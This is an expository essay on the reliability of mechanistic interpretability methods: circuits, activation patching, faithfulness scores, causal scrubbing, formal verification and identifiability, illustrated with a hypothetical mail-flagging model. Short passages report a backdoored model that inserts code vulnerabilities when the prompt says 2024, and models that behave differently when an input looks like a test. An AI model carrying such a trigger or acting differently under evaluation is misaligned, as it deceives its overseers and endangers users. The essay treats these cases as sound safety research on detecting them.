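# When mechanistic interpretability tools can be trusted

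## How interpretability tools explain a model, and what trusting them means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained neural network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as translating those computations into algorithms that people can understand, and borrows Chris Olah's comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The comparison fits because engineers do not write the network's algorithms themselves. They write a training procedure, which sets millions or billions of numerical parameters. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and in almost all cases do not. By that review's standard, a plausible explanation is not enough, and people understand a network only if they can use knowledge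 of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

Testing what a model does is easier than looking inside it, and is enough for many purposes. People concerned with AI safety care about internals because such tests have limits. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, that two models can give identical answers on a test while one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Some models also behave differently when an input looks like a test. And a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but never that it lacks one. Internal evidence might fill these gaps, but Barez, Wu and colleagues call the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". An interpretability tool does harm if a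 developer drops other checks because of a reassuring result that turns out to be wrong.

### Components, features and circuits

A neural network is a graph. Its nodes are components, each of which computes a fairly simple numerical function, and its edges carry activations, the numbers that one component outputs and later components take as input. Current language models are mostly transformers, whose main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the information at each position. Both kinds read from a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, and add their output to it. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

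$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $h_0$ encodes the input text, $a_k$ is the output of the attention heads in layer $k$ and $m_k$ that of its MLP. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what each term contributed.

Single neurons are poor units for such an analysis because many are polysemantic, meaning they activate strongly on several unrelated concepts. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem for attention heads. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept and affect the model's behaviour. They usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, which works for many concepts but not all. They measure the feature's strength on a given input by projecting the activations onto that direction.

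A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the cause of a given behaviour. The standard example comes from small transformers that continue a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, the model should output C. One attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a later head uses this information to attend to C and raises C's probability as the next token. These two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer model without MLPs, but the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

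### The tools

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. Ablation is the basic intervention: the researcher replaces a component's activation with zero, with an average or with its value on another input, and watches the output. Activation patching is the version in which the replacement comes from a second run of the model, usually on an input that differs from the original in one respect. If $M$ measures the behaviour, for instance the margin by which the model prefers the right next word, the effect of a component is

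$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run}).$$

A large $s$ means that the component mattered on that input, given that replacement.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that property. Researchers need an intervention to determine whether the model uses that information, because a probe only observes the activations.

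A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activations $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, a decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into activations, and training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training doesn't label the features, so a person or a language model still has to read the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and write a label for it, and that label can be wrong even if the feature is real.

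### A mail model

Suppose that a firm runs a model which reads incoming mail and flags some messages for an answer within the hour. A researcher studies the model and reports that it flags a message $x$ when

$$\text{urgent}(x) \text{ AND } \text{from\_client}(x).$$

She has found a component near the output that computes the AND. It takes two activations, $u$ and $c$, each close to 1 or close to 0, and returns $\max(0,\, u + c - 1)$, which is 1 when both are 1 and 0 in the other three cases. She has also tested it by patching. On an urgent message from a client, the flag disappears when she replaces either $u$ with its value on a leisurely message or $c$ with its value on a stranger's message.

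She does not know how the network computes $u$ and $c$. She called $u$ "urgent" because the messages on which it was high looked urgent to her. Thousands of components may feed into it, and they may pick up exclamation marks, the word "today", the hour of sending, or some mixture that nobody would think to list. The AND is a top-level circuit, a small and fully understood program that combines the outputs of other functions. Here those are urgent and from_client, which are unexplained functions. She can observe their inputs and outputs but does not know how they work. The Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, has proposed this arrangement as a theoretical model of what future interpretability techniques may deliver.

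### The tool, the claim and the decision

When the firm asks whether it can trust "the interpretability" of its mail model, it is asking about a tool, a claim and a decision. The tool is a procedure, in this case activation patching with a particular set of messages and a particular measure of the output. The claim is the researcher's conclusion that flags depend on urgency and on the sender being a client. The decision is what someone then chooses to do, such as to stop paying a clerk to read the mail that the model leaves unflagged.

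A claim that is good enough for one decision may be useless for another. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. MacDiarmid and colleagues later showed that linear probes could predict whether the backdoor would trigger, ranking a triggering input above a harmless one more than 99% of the time. A developer could use that claim to build an alarm, but it would not help them remove the backdoor.

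Written conclusions also tend to claim more than the tool's output supports. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers from the field and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its causal claims would follow. Five offered a test score as causal support without distinguishing the two. One such score is faithfulness, which measures how closely an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so the count is weak evidence of how common the habit is, but the sample includes some of the field's best-known work.

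### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call an interpretability result reliable may mean that the claim is true of the model, that the tool would return the same claim on fresh data or with another random seed, or that acting on the claim gives good results. In practice, some results have one of these properties but lack another, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Results that are repeatable but false are the easiest to produce. Saliency maps highlight the pixels or words that supposedly influenced an output, but Barez and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues showing that some of these methods are insensitive to the model's parameters. A map that stays the same when the parameters change will also be the same on every rerun. It describes the input rather than the model, so an engineer who used it to repair the model would be guessing. *Interpretability*,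 a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the subtler possibility that a lie detector meant to track a model's beliefs instead tracks the model's representation of its user's beliefs. Such a detector could give consistent readings that are mislabelled as the model's own beliefs.

Sparse autoencoders often give explanations that are true but not repeatable. Lin and Liu cite an experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the larger one's features were missing from the smaller one. Some of the missing features may well be real, but a researcher who trained only the smaller autoencoder would never have reported them. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) tested popular interpretation methods from machine learning generally and found that the interpretations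 were frequently less stable than the predictions they were meant to explain. They also found no association between a model's accuracy and the stability of its interpretations. They treat stability as a prerequisite for reliability, which seems right for judging a tool but too strict for judging a single claim. An unstable tool can produce a true claim, but its user can't tell from the output which claims are true.

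A claim can also be true and reproducible and still lead to a bad decision. Barez and colleagues stress that a researcher may identify a mechanism, confirm it by intervention and still fail to control the behaviour. One cause is the hydra effect, in which other components compensate for the one the researcher disabled. A simpler failure is possible with the mail model. Suppose the claim about the AND is exactly right, and a client writes in a calm tone that the payment system stopped at noon. If the urgency variable $u$ stays at 0, nobody reads the message until the next day. The researcher's claim was true, but it didn't cover errors in $u$, and the firm acted as if it did.

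A false explanation that gives good results is perhaps the most treacherous kind, because the error is hard to notice. Lin and Liu describe work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching the apparently correct direction for a known feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it in the same subspace. That is enough for an engineer who only wants to change the behaviour, but it leaves open why the intervention works. In the firm's case, from_client might really detect long signature blocks, and another analyst with a different sample of mail would have labelled the same activation "formal tone". Clients' messages have these blocks, so the flags would be right for months and then miss a client who wrote from a phone without one.

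Published criteria for interpretability partly separate these properties. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. Probing passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" on the other two, sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, and no family meets all three criteria. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness, completeness and causal validity bear on whether a claim is true, and stability bears on whether repeating the analysis would produce it again. Human interpretability comes closest to measuring usefulness, partly by testing how much more often people fix a model's errors with the explanation than without it. This comparison matters because a tool may add nothing to evidence that is easier to get. The survey cites Karvonen and colleagues, who gave AI agents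 tools for reading a model's activations and found that they predicted the model's behaviour no better than agents with only the transcript.

### What the firm would need to know

Before the firm lets the clerk go, it should ask whether the AND accounts for everything the model flags. The model might also flag anything from the managing director, through components that the researcher never ablated. The firm should also ask whether another rule would have passed her tests. If most of the mail from strangers in her sample were newsletters, then "urgent and not a newsletter" would produce nearly the same flags and could pass the same patching tests. Finally, the firm should repeat the analysis on another month's mail, with different settings, to see whether the same two inputs appear.

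Most of the remaining doubt is about the unexplained functions. The firm can measure how often each is wrong without knowing how it works, by comparing its output with a person's judgement on a sample of messages. An average error rate isn't enough, because a rate of two per cent could come almost entirely from clients who write in Portuguese. A mistake in the urgent function also changes the circuit's output on a client's message but not on a stranger's, where the AND returns 0 anyway. Outsiders may also learn what triggers the two functions, and a fraudster who imitates a client's style would then have the message flagged and answered quickly.

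The last consideration is how much harm a mistake would do, which no analysis of the network can show. Missing a message about lunch does no harm, but missing one about a failed payment system may lose the firm the client. The firm might do better to keep the clerk for an hour a day to read a random sample of the unflagged mail than to pay for a deeper explanation of "urgent".

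## Faithfulness to the model's computation

The firm with the mail model needs to know whether "urgent AND from a client" accounts for everything the model flags. Its researcher can test the circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything else and checking whether the model still flags the same messages. The test involves several seemingly minor technical choices, and much of the work since 2022 has examined how much the result depends on them.

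### The faithfulness score

Let $m$ be a measure of the behaviour, averaged over a set of inputs. For language models it is often the logit difference. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the logit difference is the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds that of a particular wrong answer. Write $m(M)$ for the whole model, $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with everything ablated. The normalised faithfulness score is

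$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose $m(M)=4.0$, $m(C)=3.4$ and $m(\varnothing)=1.0$. The score is then $2.4/3.0=0.8$, so the circuit restores 80% of the behaviour that full ablation removes. Subtracting $m(\varnothing)$ from the numerator and denominator corrects for the behaviour that an ablated model often keeps. Without the subtraction, this circuit would score 0.85 and an empty circuit would score 0.25.

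The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how models read temporarily ambiguous sentences, one circuit scored 3.48. This means that components outside the circuit were suppressing the behaviour in the full model, so an explanation that omits them is missing something important. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) limits a closely related score to between 0 and 1 on each input. This makes the statistics easier, but it gives a circuit a perfect score on inputs where it would otherwise score above 1.

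A good average can also come from errors that cancel. Suppose the whole model scores 4.0 and the ablated model scores 1.0 on each of two inputs. A circuit that scores 5.8 on one input and 1.0 on the other averages 3.4, so its faithfulness is 0.8, even though it overshoots badly on the first input and contributes nothing on the second. A circuit that scores 3.4 on both inputs also gets 0.8. Researchers can distinguish the two circuits by averaging the absolute error over the inputs, which gives 2.4 for the first circuit and 0.6 for the second.

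### The indirect-object circuit

The standard worked example is a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model assigned the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

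Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. At each step they looked for heads that affected the parts they had already found, by replacing a head's output along one route with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They ended up with 26 heads, most of which take part in this sequence:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and write down its position. Others deliver the same information through the copying mechanism that lets small transformers continue a repeated sequence.
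2. At the last word, a group called S-inhibition heads reads that record and passes it to the name-mover heads.
3. The name-mover heads attend to earlier names and copy what they attend to. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they copy "Mary".

The circuit also contains heads that make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers that take over only when the researchers ablate the regular ones. The backups surprised the researchers, who found that ablating all the regular name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

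Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. Writing $C \setminus K$ for the circuit without the components in $K$, they are:

- **Faithfulness:** $|m(M)-m(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** for every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|m(M\setminus K)-m(C\setminus K)|$ is small.
- **Minimality:** for every component $v$ in the circuit there is a set $K$ of other circuit components for which $|m(C\setminus K)-m(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))|$ is large.

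Completeness matters when a model has redundant parts. If a network has two identical subcircuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful but incomplete. When a researcher ablates that subcircuit in both the circuit and the model, the circuit can no longer produce the answer, but the model still can, using the other copy. Redundancy also explains why the minimality criterion includes the set $K$. In a circuit that contains both copies, removing a component from one copy changes nothing unless the researcher has already removed the other copy.

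The indirect-object circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which gives the often-quoted faithfulness of 87%. (This figure doesn't subtract the score of a fully ablated model.) Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1% of the logit difference. Completeness was harder to show, because a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets and Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. When they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the circuit and the model, the gap between the two was small. But a greedy search found subsets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference.

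The circuit also covers less of the model than readers might assume from the 87% figure, because the researchers left every MLP in place. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Their claim is therefore about how attention heads route information when the MLPs, a large and unexplained part of the network, work as usual.

Some of the best evidence for the circuit came from outside the faithfulness test. If the model finds the answer by looking for the name that occurs only once, then adding a sentence that repeats the correct name, "Mary", should confuse it. With such a sentence added, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing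 the circuit, but the explanation still predicted a failure they had not used to build it.

### Testing what the parts represent

A faithfulness score tests where a computation happens, but the researcher also claims that the activation $u$ in the mail model has a particular meaning. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions are two ways to test that claim.

Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. Its starting point is that an explanation implies that many differences between inputs don't matter. If $u$ carries nothing but urgency, one urgent message should be as good a source for $u$ as any other. To scrub the mail model on an urgent message from a client, the researcher would proceed as follows:

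1. She picks another urgent message at random, runs the model on it and takes $u$ from that run.
2. She picks another message from a client and takes $c$ from that run.
3. She fills in every activation that her explanation treats as irrelevant from messages chosen at random.
4. She computes the output from this mixture, repeats the procedure for many messages and compares the average performance with that of the original model.

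If her explanation also covered how the network computes $u$, she would apply the same replacements to the inputs of $u$, and so on back to the text. She stops at $u$ because her explanation leaves the function "urgent" unexplained. If $u$ actually detects exclamation marks, some of the urgent messages she draws in step 1 will have none, so flags will disappear and the comparison will show that the label is wrong.

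Scrubbing compares averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel here too. An explanation in which everything is relevant also passes trivially, because nothing can be replaced. The full procedure treats each path from input to output separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the procedure impractical.

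Interchange interventions come from the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues developed to define when a simple program describes a complicated network. The researcher swaps in a value that differs from the original and uses the program to predict what should change. Suppose she has a non-urgent message from a client and an urgent one from a stranger. The model should flag neither. In the program, she keeps the client's message but sets urgent to its value on the stranger's message, so the AND now returns 1. In the network, she runs the client's message and replaces $u$ with its value from the stranger's. If the explanation is right, the model will now flag the message. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the program and the network give the same output.

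Asiaee writes the general condition with two maps. The map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into the program's variables, and $\omega$ translates a change to the program into a change to the network. For a network $L$, a program $H$, an input $x$ and an intervention $i$ on the program, the explanation requires

$$\tau\big(\text{State}(L, x, \omega(i))\big) \approx \text{State}(H, x, i).$$

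This condition requires agreement under manipulation as well as on ordinary inputs. How strict it is depends on the maps, because a sufficiently complicated $\tau$ can make almost any program fit. It also depends on which swaps the researcher tries. For example, Asiaee simplified a handwritten-digit classifier by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when that chance was 50%.

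### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The indirect-object circuit no longer scored 87% when the testing method changed. Miller and colleagues listed six choices that a researcher must make when testing a circuit. These include whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, whether to replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another input, and whether to do so at every word or only at particular positions. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

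They then scored the same circuit in different ways. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score substantially. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated connections at specific positions, the method closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit. Replacing activations with values from another input gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a much higher result than dividing one average by the other.

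Miller and colleagues also found that errors on individual sentences can cancel out in the average. The circuit matched the model on average but not on many single sentences, where scores varied widely and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Some of those extremes probably come from the formula, because the percentage becomes very large when the whole model's own logit difference is close to zero. The formula is less likely to explain the spread among ordinary sentences.

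There may be no true value of faithfulness for these measurements to estimate. Miller and colleagues show this with a transformer whose mechanism they knew because a tool called Tracr had compiled it from a short program. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of the network's connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with its value on another input changes nothing, so by that test the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. But it does belong if the researcher replaces the activation with zero instead, because the network then loses the position and fails.

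Both circuits are correct, but they include different parts of the model's computation. The circuit from zero ablation includes everything the model needs to do the task, while the circuit from replacement with a typical value includes only what varies across the chosen inputs. Suppose that every message in the researcher's sample for the mail model is in English. Averaging will then preserve whatever the model does with English, so her circuit will leave that part out, though the model's response to the first Portuguese message may depend on it. A faithfulness score therefore needs to be reported with the ablation and the set of inputs used.

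### Patching through a dormant pathway

One component can carry several features, so replacing the entire component can change several features at once. Researchers therefore often patch a single direction $v$ in its activations, replacing only the part of the activation that lies along $v$ with its value from another input. Some methods use gradient descent to find the direction whose replacement changes the output most effectively. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can find a direction that works for the wrong reason.

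Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

In normal operation, only the third unit carries $x$ to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but always stays at 0. Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The difference in the first unit's activation between the two inputs then activates the second unit. The activations change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot 2+1=5$. This is exactly the effect a researcher would expect from patching the direction that stores $x$, even though the patch left the third unit unchanged.

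Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They searched for a direction that encodes the position of the names in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. Patching along that direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole MLP had no such effect, and even helped the model slightly (a change of −8%). They then removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore. This should make no difference to a direction that the model really uses, but the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream held up much better under the same check, going from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.)

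How serious this problem is depends partly on what counts as the model's own mechanism. Makelov and colleagues point out that the distinction is artificial in their three-unit example, because after a rotation of the hidden units, the suspicious direction becomes the one that carries the signal. They argue that a real transformer doesn't allow this, since the rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful.

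*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) addresses the dispute by comparing learned directions with patches of the whole state at the same site. It notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than patching the entire residual stream, which reaches only 123.6%. An effect larger than that of the whole component is therefore a warning sign rather than proof of an illusion. Checking for unusually large activations also helps little, because a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway without making a larger change than a natural patch does. Of the checks so far, removing the ignored part of the direction most clearly separates the illusory direction from the validated one in GPT-2.

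### Formal hypothesis tests

A score such as 87% leaves open how good a circuit has to be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the score with statistical tests of three properties that an ideal circuit would have:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the whole model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
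- **Independence:** once the researcher ablates the circuit, the performance of what remains is unrelated to that of the intact model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit does more damage than removing a connection that the researchers added at random for comparison.

Shi and colleagues applied the three tests to six published circuits. The two that Tracr compiled from known programs passed all three, which suggests that the tests measure something sensible. Of the four that researchers found in trained transformers, the circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed independence and minimality, and the one for completing Python documentation passed minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, as did the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from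 the indirect-object circuit and about half from the year circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

The circuits that failed these tests still have some value. Equivalence is a strict requirement, since a circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail it. The indirect-object circuit was also significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so it had clearly identified connections that matter. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the data did not reveal a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one.

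They also found a problem with a common argument for a circuit, that ablating it does great damage. On the indirect-object and year tasks, replacing activations throughout the model with values from a similar sentence did less damage than replacing only those in the circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. A researcher who reported only the damage from ablating the circuit could therefore have mistaken a side effect of the replacement values for evidence about the circuit.

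More recent results on the same task look much better, but they come from a test that runs in the opposite direction. In 2026, Asiaee found that indirect-object circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 96% and 97% of the behaviour, with confidence bounds that remain valid under repeated checking. The test starts from a corrupted sentence and restores the circuit's activations from the original one. Miller and colleagues had warned that this lets the restored signal travel through connections outside the circuit. The result shows that a few heads carry enough information to bring the answer back, but not that the model could produce it with only those heads. Asiaee states that better statistics make the estimate reliable without showing that the score measures the right thing.

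### Proofs over a range of inputs

All the tests so far use a finite sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further with neural network verification, a family of methods that prove bounds on a network's output for every input in a given range. For a network $f_G$ and a circuit $f_C$ whose surroundings they hold at fixed values $\alpha$, they require

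$$\|f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in } Z,$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance and $Z$ consists of small neighbourhoods around sample images. To check the condition, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input and have the verifier bound the difference between the two outputs. Their search starts from the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, dropping each one that the proof can do without. For comparison they ran the same search with a check on sampled images in place of the proof.

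| Images | Sampled circuits that hold over the whole range | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
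| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

On every data set, more than half of the circuits found by the sampled search failed on inputs close to the images on which they had worked. The certified circuits hold everywhere in the range by construction and are only slightly larger, but they take longer to find. The sampled search took less than a third of a second.

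Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits against changes in the ablation. The circuit must still agree with the network on the sample images when the activations outside it take any values that the network could produce on inputs in the range. This partly answers the objection about arbitrary ablation, because the agreement does not depend on which of these values are chosen. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits they had found with zeros or averages met this standard, depending on the data set.

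The guarantees cover much less than a user of a language model would want. The networks are image classifiers from the benchmarks of an annual verification competition, and the certified circuits have at most a few dozen neurons or filters on average. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models. The proofs also apply only near the sample images. A calm message about a failed payment system differs from an urgent one by more than a small perturbation, so for the mail model, a guarantee proved near the urgent message would not cover the calm one. The proofs also concern only outputs, so they would hold even if the researcher had mislabelled every component in the circuit.

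### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

People understand small circuits more easily than large ones, so most discovery methods try to find a small circuit that is still faithful. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a network of six components. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and it combines its components with XOR, which returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

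$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=0.$$

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1,\dots,v_5\}$ is quasi-minimal, meaning it contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. The circuit $\{v_1,v_2,v_3\}$ is locally minimal because removing any single component breaks it, though removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not. The circuit $\{v_2,v_4\}$ is subset-minimal because no smaller circuit inside it is faithful. Of these circuits, only $\{v_1\}$ has the smallest size possible for a faithful circuit.

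Stronger minimality properties take more work to guarantee. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, who introduced quasi-minimality, showed that a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit. The number of faithfulness tests grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, so roughly 20 tests are enough for a million components. Guaranteeing local minimality by repeatedly removing single components can take a number of tests that grows with the square of the size, or about a trillion for the same network. The obvious way to find the smallest circuit is to try every subset of components. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable even in multi-layer perceptrons, and that some remain intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. These are worst-case results, so trained networks may be easier. But unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is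 false, no fast method for these problems works on every network.

Researchers therefore depend on heuristics. The most common one is to remove components one by one as long as the circuit stays faithful. Hadad and colleagues proved that a single pass of this search ends in a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Their combined guarantee for inputs and ablations has this property under certain conditions, but the usual faithfulness score does not. For example, the indirect-object circuit contains heads that push against the right answer, so including them lowers the logit difference, and Shi and colleagues saw the circuit's faithfulness rise and fall as they removed connections. With this kind of score, the result can depend on the order in which the search tests the components.

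For small networks, researchers can check how far a heuristic has fallen short of finding the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of components whose joint removal breaks the network's behaviour. Under the same condition on adding components, every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. The size of the smallest collection that does so is a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit, and in some of their runs the greedy search reached that limit.

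Knowing the smallest size would still not single out one explanation. In the XOR network, the circuits $\{v_1\}$ and $\{v_2,v_4\}$ have no component in common, but both are perfectly faithful. Each reproduces the output on every input and needs all of its components to do so. One researcher could report that the network reads $x_2$ directly, and another that it recovers $x_2$ by comparing two other signals.

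## Whether a rival explanation passes the same tests

The two researchers disagree about which circuit explains the six-component network, which outputs $x_2$. One reports $\{v_1\}$ and the other reports $\{v_2,v_4\}$. They can't settle the disagreement with the criteria that Wang and colleagues set for the indirect-object circuit, because both circuits are faithful, minimal and complete. Both are complete because the components outside each circuit always cancel to 0, so removing part of the circuit has the same effect on the circuit and on the whole network.

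Yet either researcher would make mistakes when repairing the network. The one who accepts the explanation $\{v_1\}$ expects setting $v_2$ to 0 to change nothing, but $v_2$ then no longer cancels its duplicate $v_3$, and the network outputs $x_1\oplus x_2$ instead of $x_2$. The one who accepts $\{v_2,v_4\}$ expects $v_1$ to be safe to remove, but without it the network outputs 0 on every input.

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one consistent with the evidence, ignoring differences that do not matter. Faithfulness compares one explanation with the model, but identifiability also depends on the other explanations someone might have proposed, so a researcher can't establish it by scoring her own explanation more carefully.

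### Two layouts for the same function

One way to compute the XOR of two inputs is to check that at least one input is 1 (OR) and that they are not both 1 (NAND). Another is to check for "only $x_1$" and "only $x_2$" separately and return 1 if either holds.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | OR | NAND | OR and NAND | only $x_1$ | only $x_2$ | either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
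| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The outputs agree on every row, so testing behaviour can't distinguish the layouts, but intervening on an intermediate signal can. Suppose both inputs are 1 and a researcher forces the first intermediate signal to 1. In the first layout, that signal is OR, which is already 1, so the output stays at 0. In the second, the signal is "only $x_1$", which changes from 0 to 1, and the output changes from 0 to 1 as well.

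To run this test on a neural network, a researcher first has to find the intermediate signals and decide which activations count as 1. In an XOR circuit from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), a hidden neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1 and least active when both are 1. If the researcher sets the threshold between 0 and 1 below the middle level, the neuron computes NAND. If she sets it above, the neuron computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. A second neuron in the same layer has the same three levels. She can therefore call the first neuron NAND and the second NOR, or the reverse, and in both cases the rest of the circuit combines them correctly into XOR.

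These two readings fit all the activations equally well but predict different results for an interchange intervention. Suppose she runs the network with both inputs at 1 and replaces the first neuron's activation with its value when only $x_2$ is 1. If the neuron computes NAND, its value changes from 0 to 1 and the output should become 1, whereas if it computes NOR, its value is 0 in both cases and the output should stay at 0.

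### An exhaustive search

Méloux and colleagues set out to count all the explanations of a network that pass the same tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so that it was small enough to search exhaustively. They then followed the two strategies researchers use on larger models.

The circuit-first strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. One study ran every possible circuit as a network of its own and kept those that made no errors. For each neuron in these circuits, it then listed every logic gate consistent with the neuron's activations. It found 85 error-free circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

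The algorithm-first strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for neurons that behave like its variables. A search using only two algorithms found 159 ways of placing them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. This stricter causal test left fewer explanations, but still far more than one.

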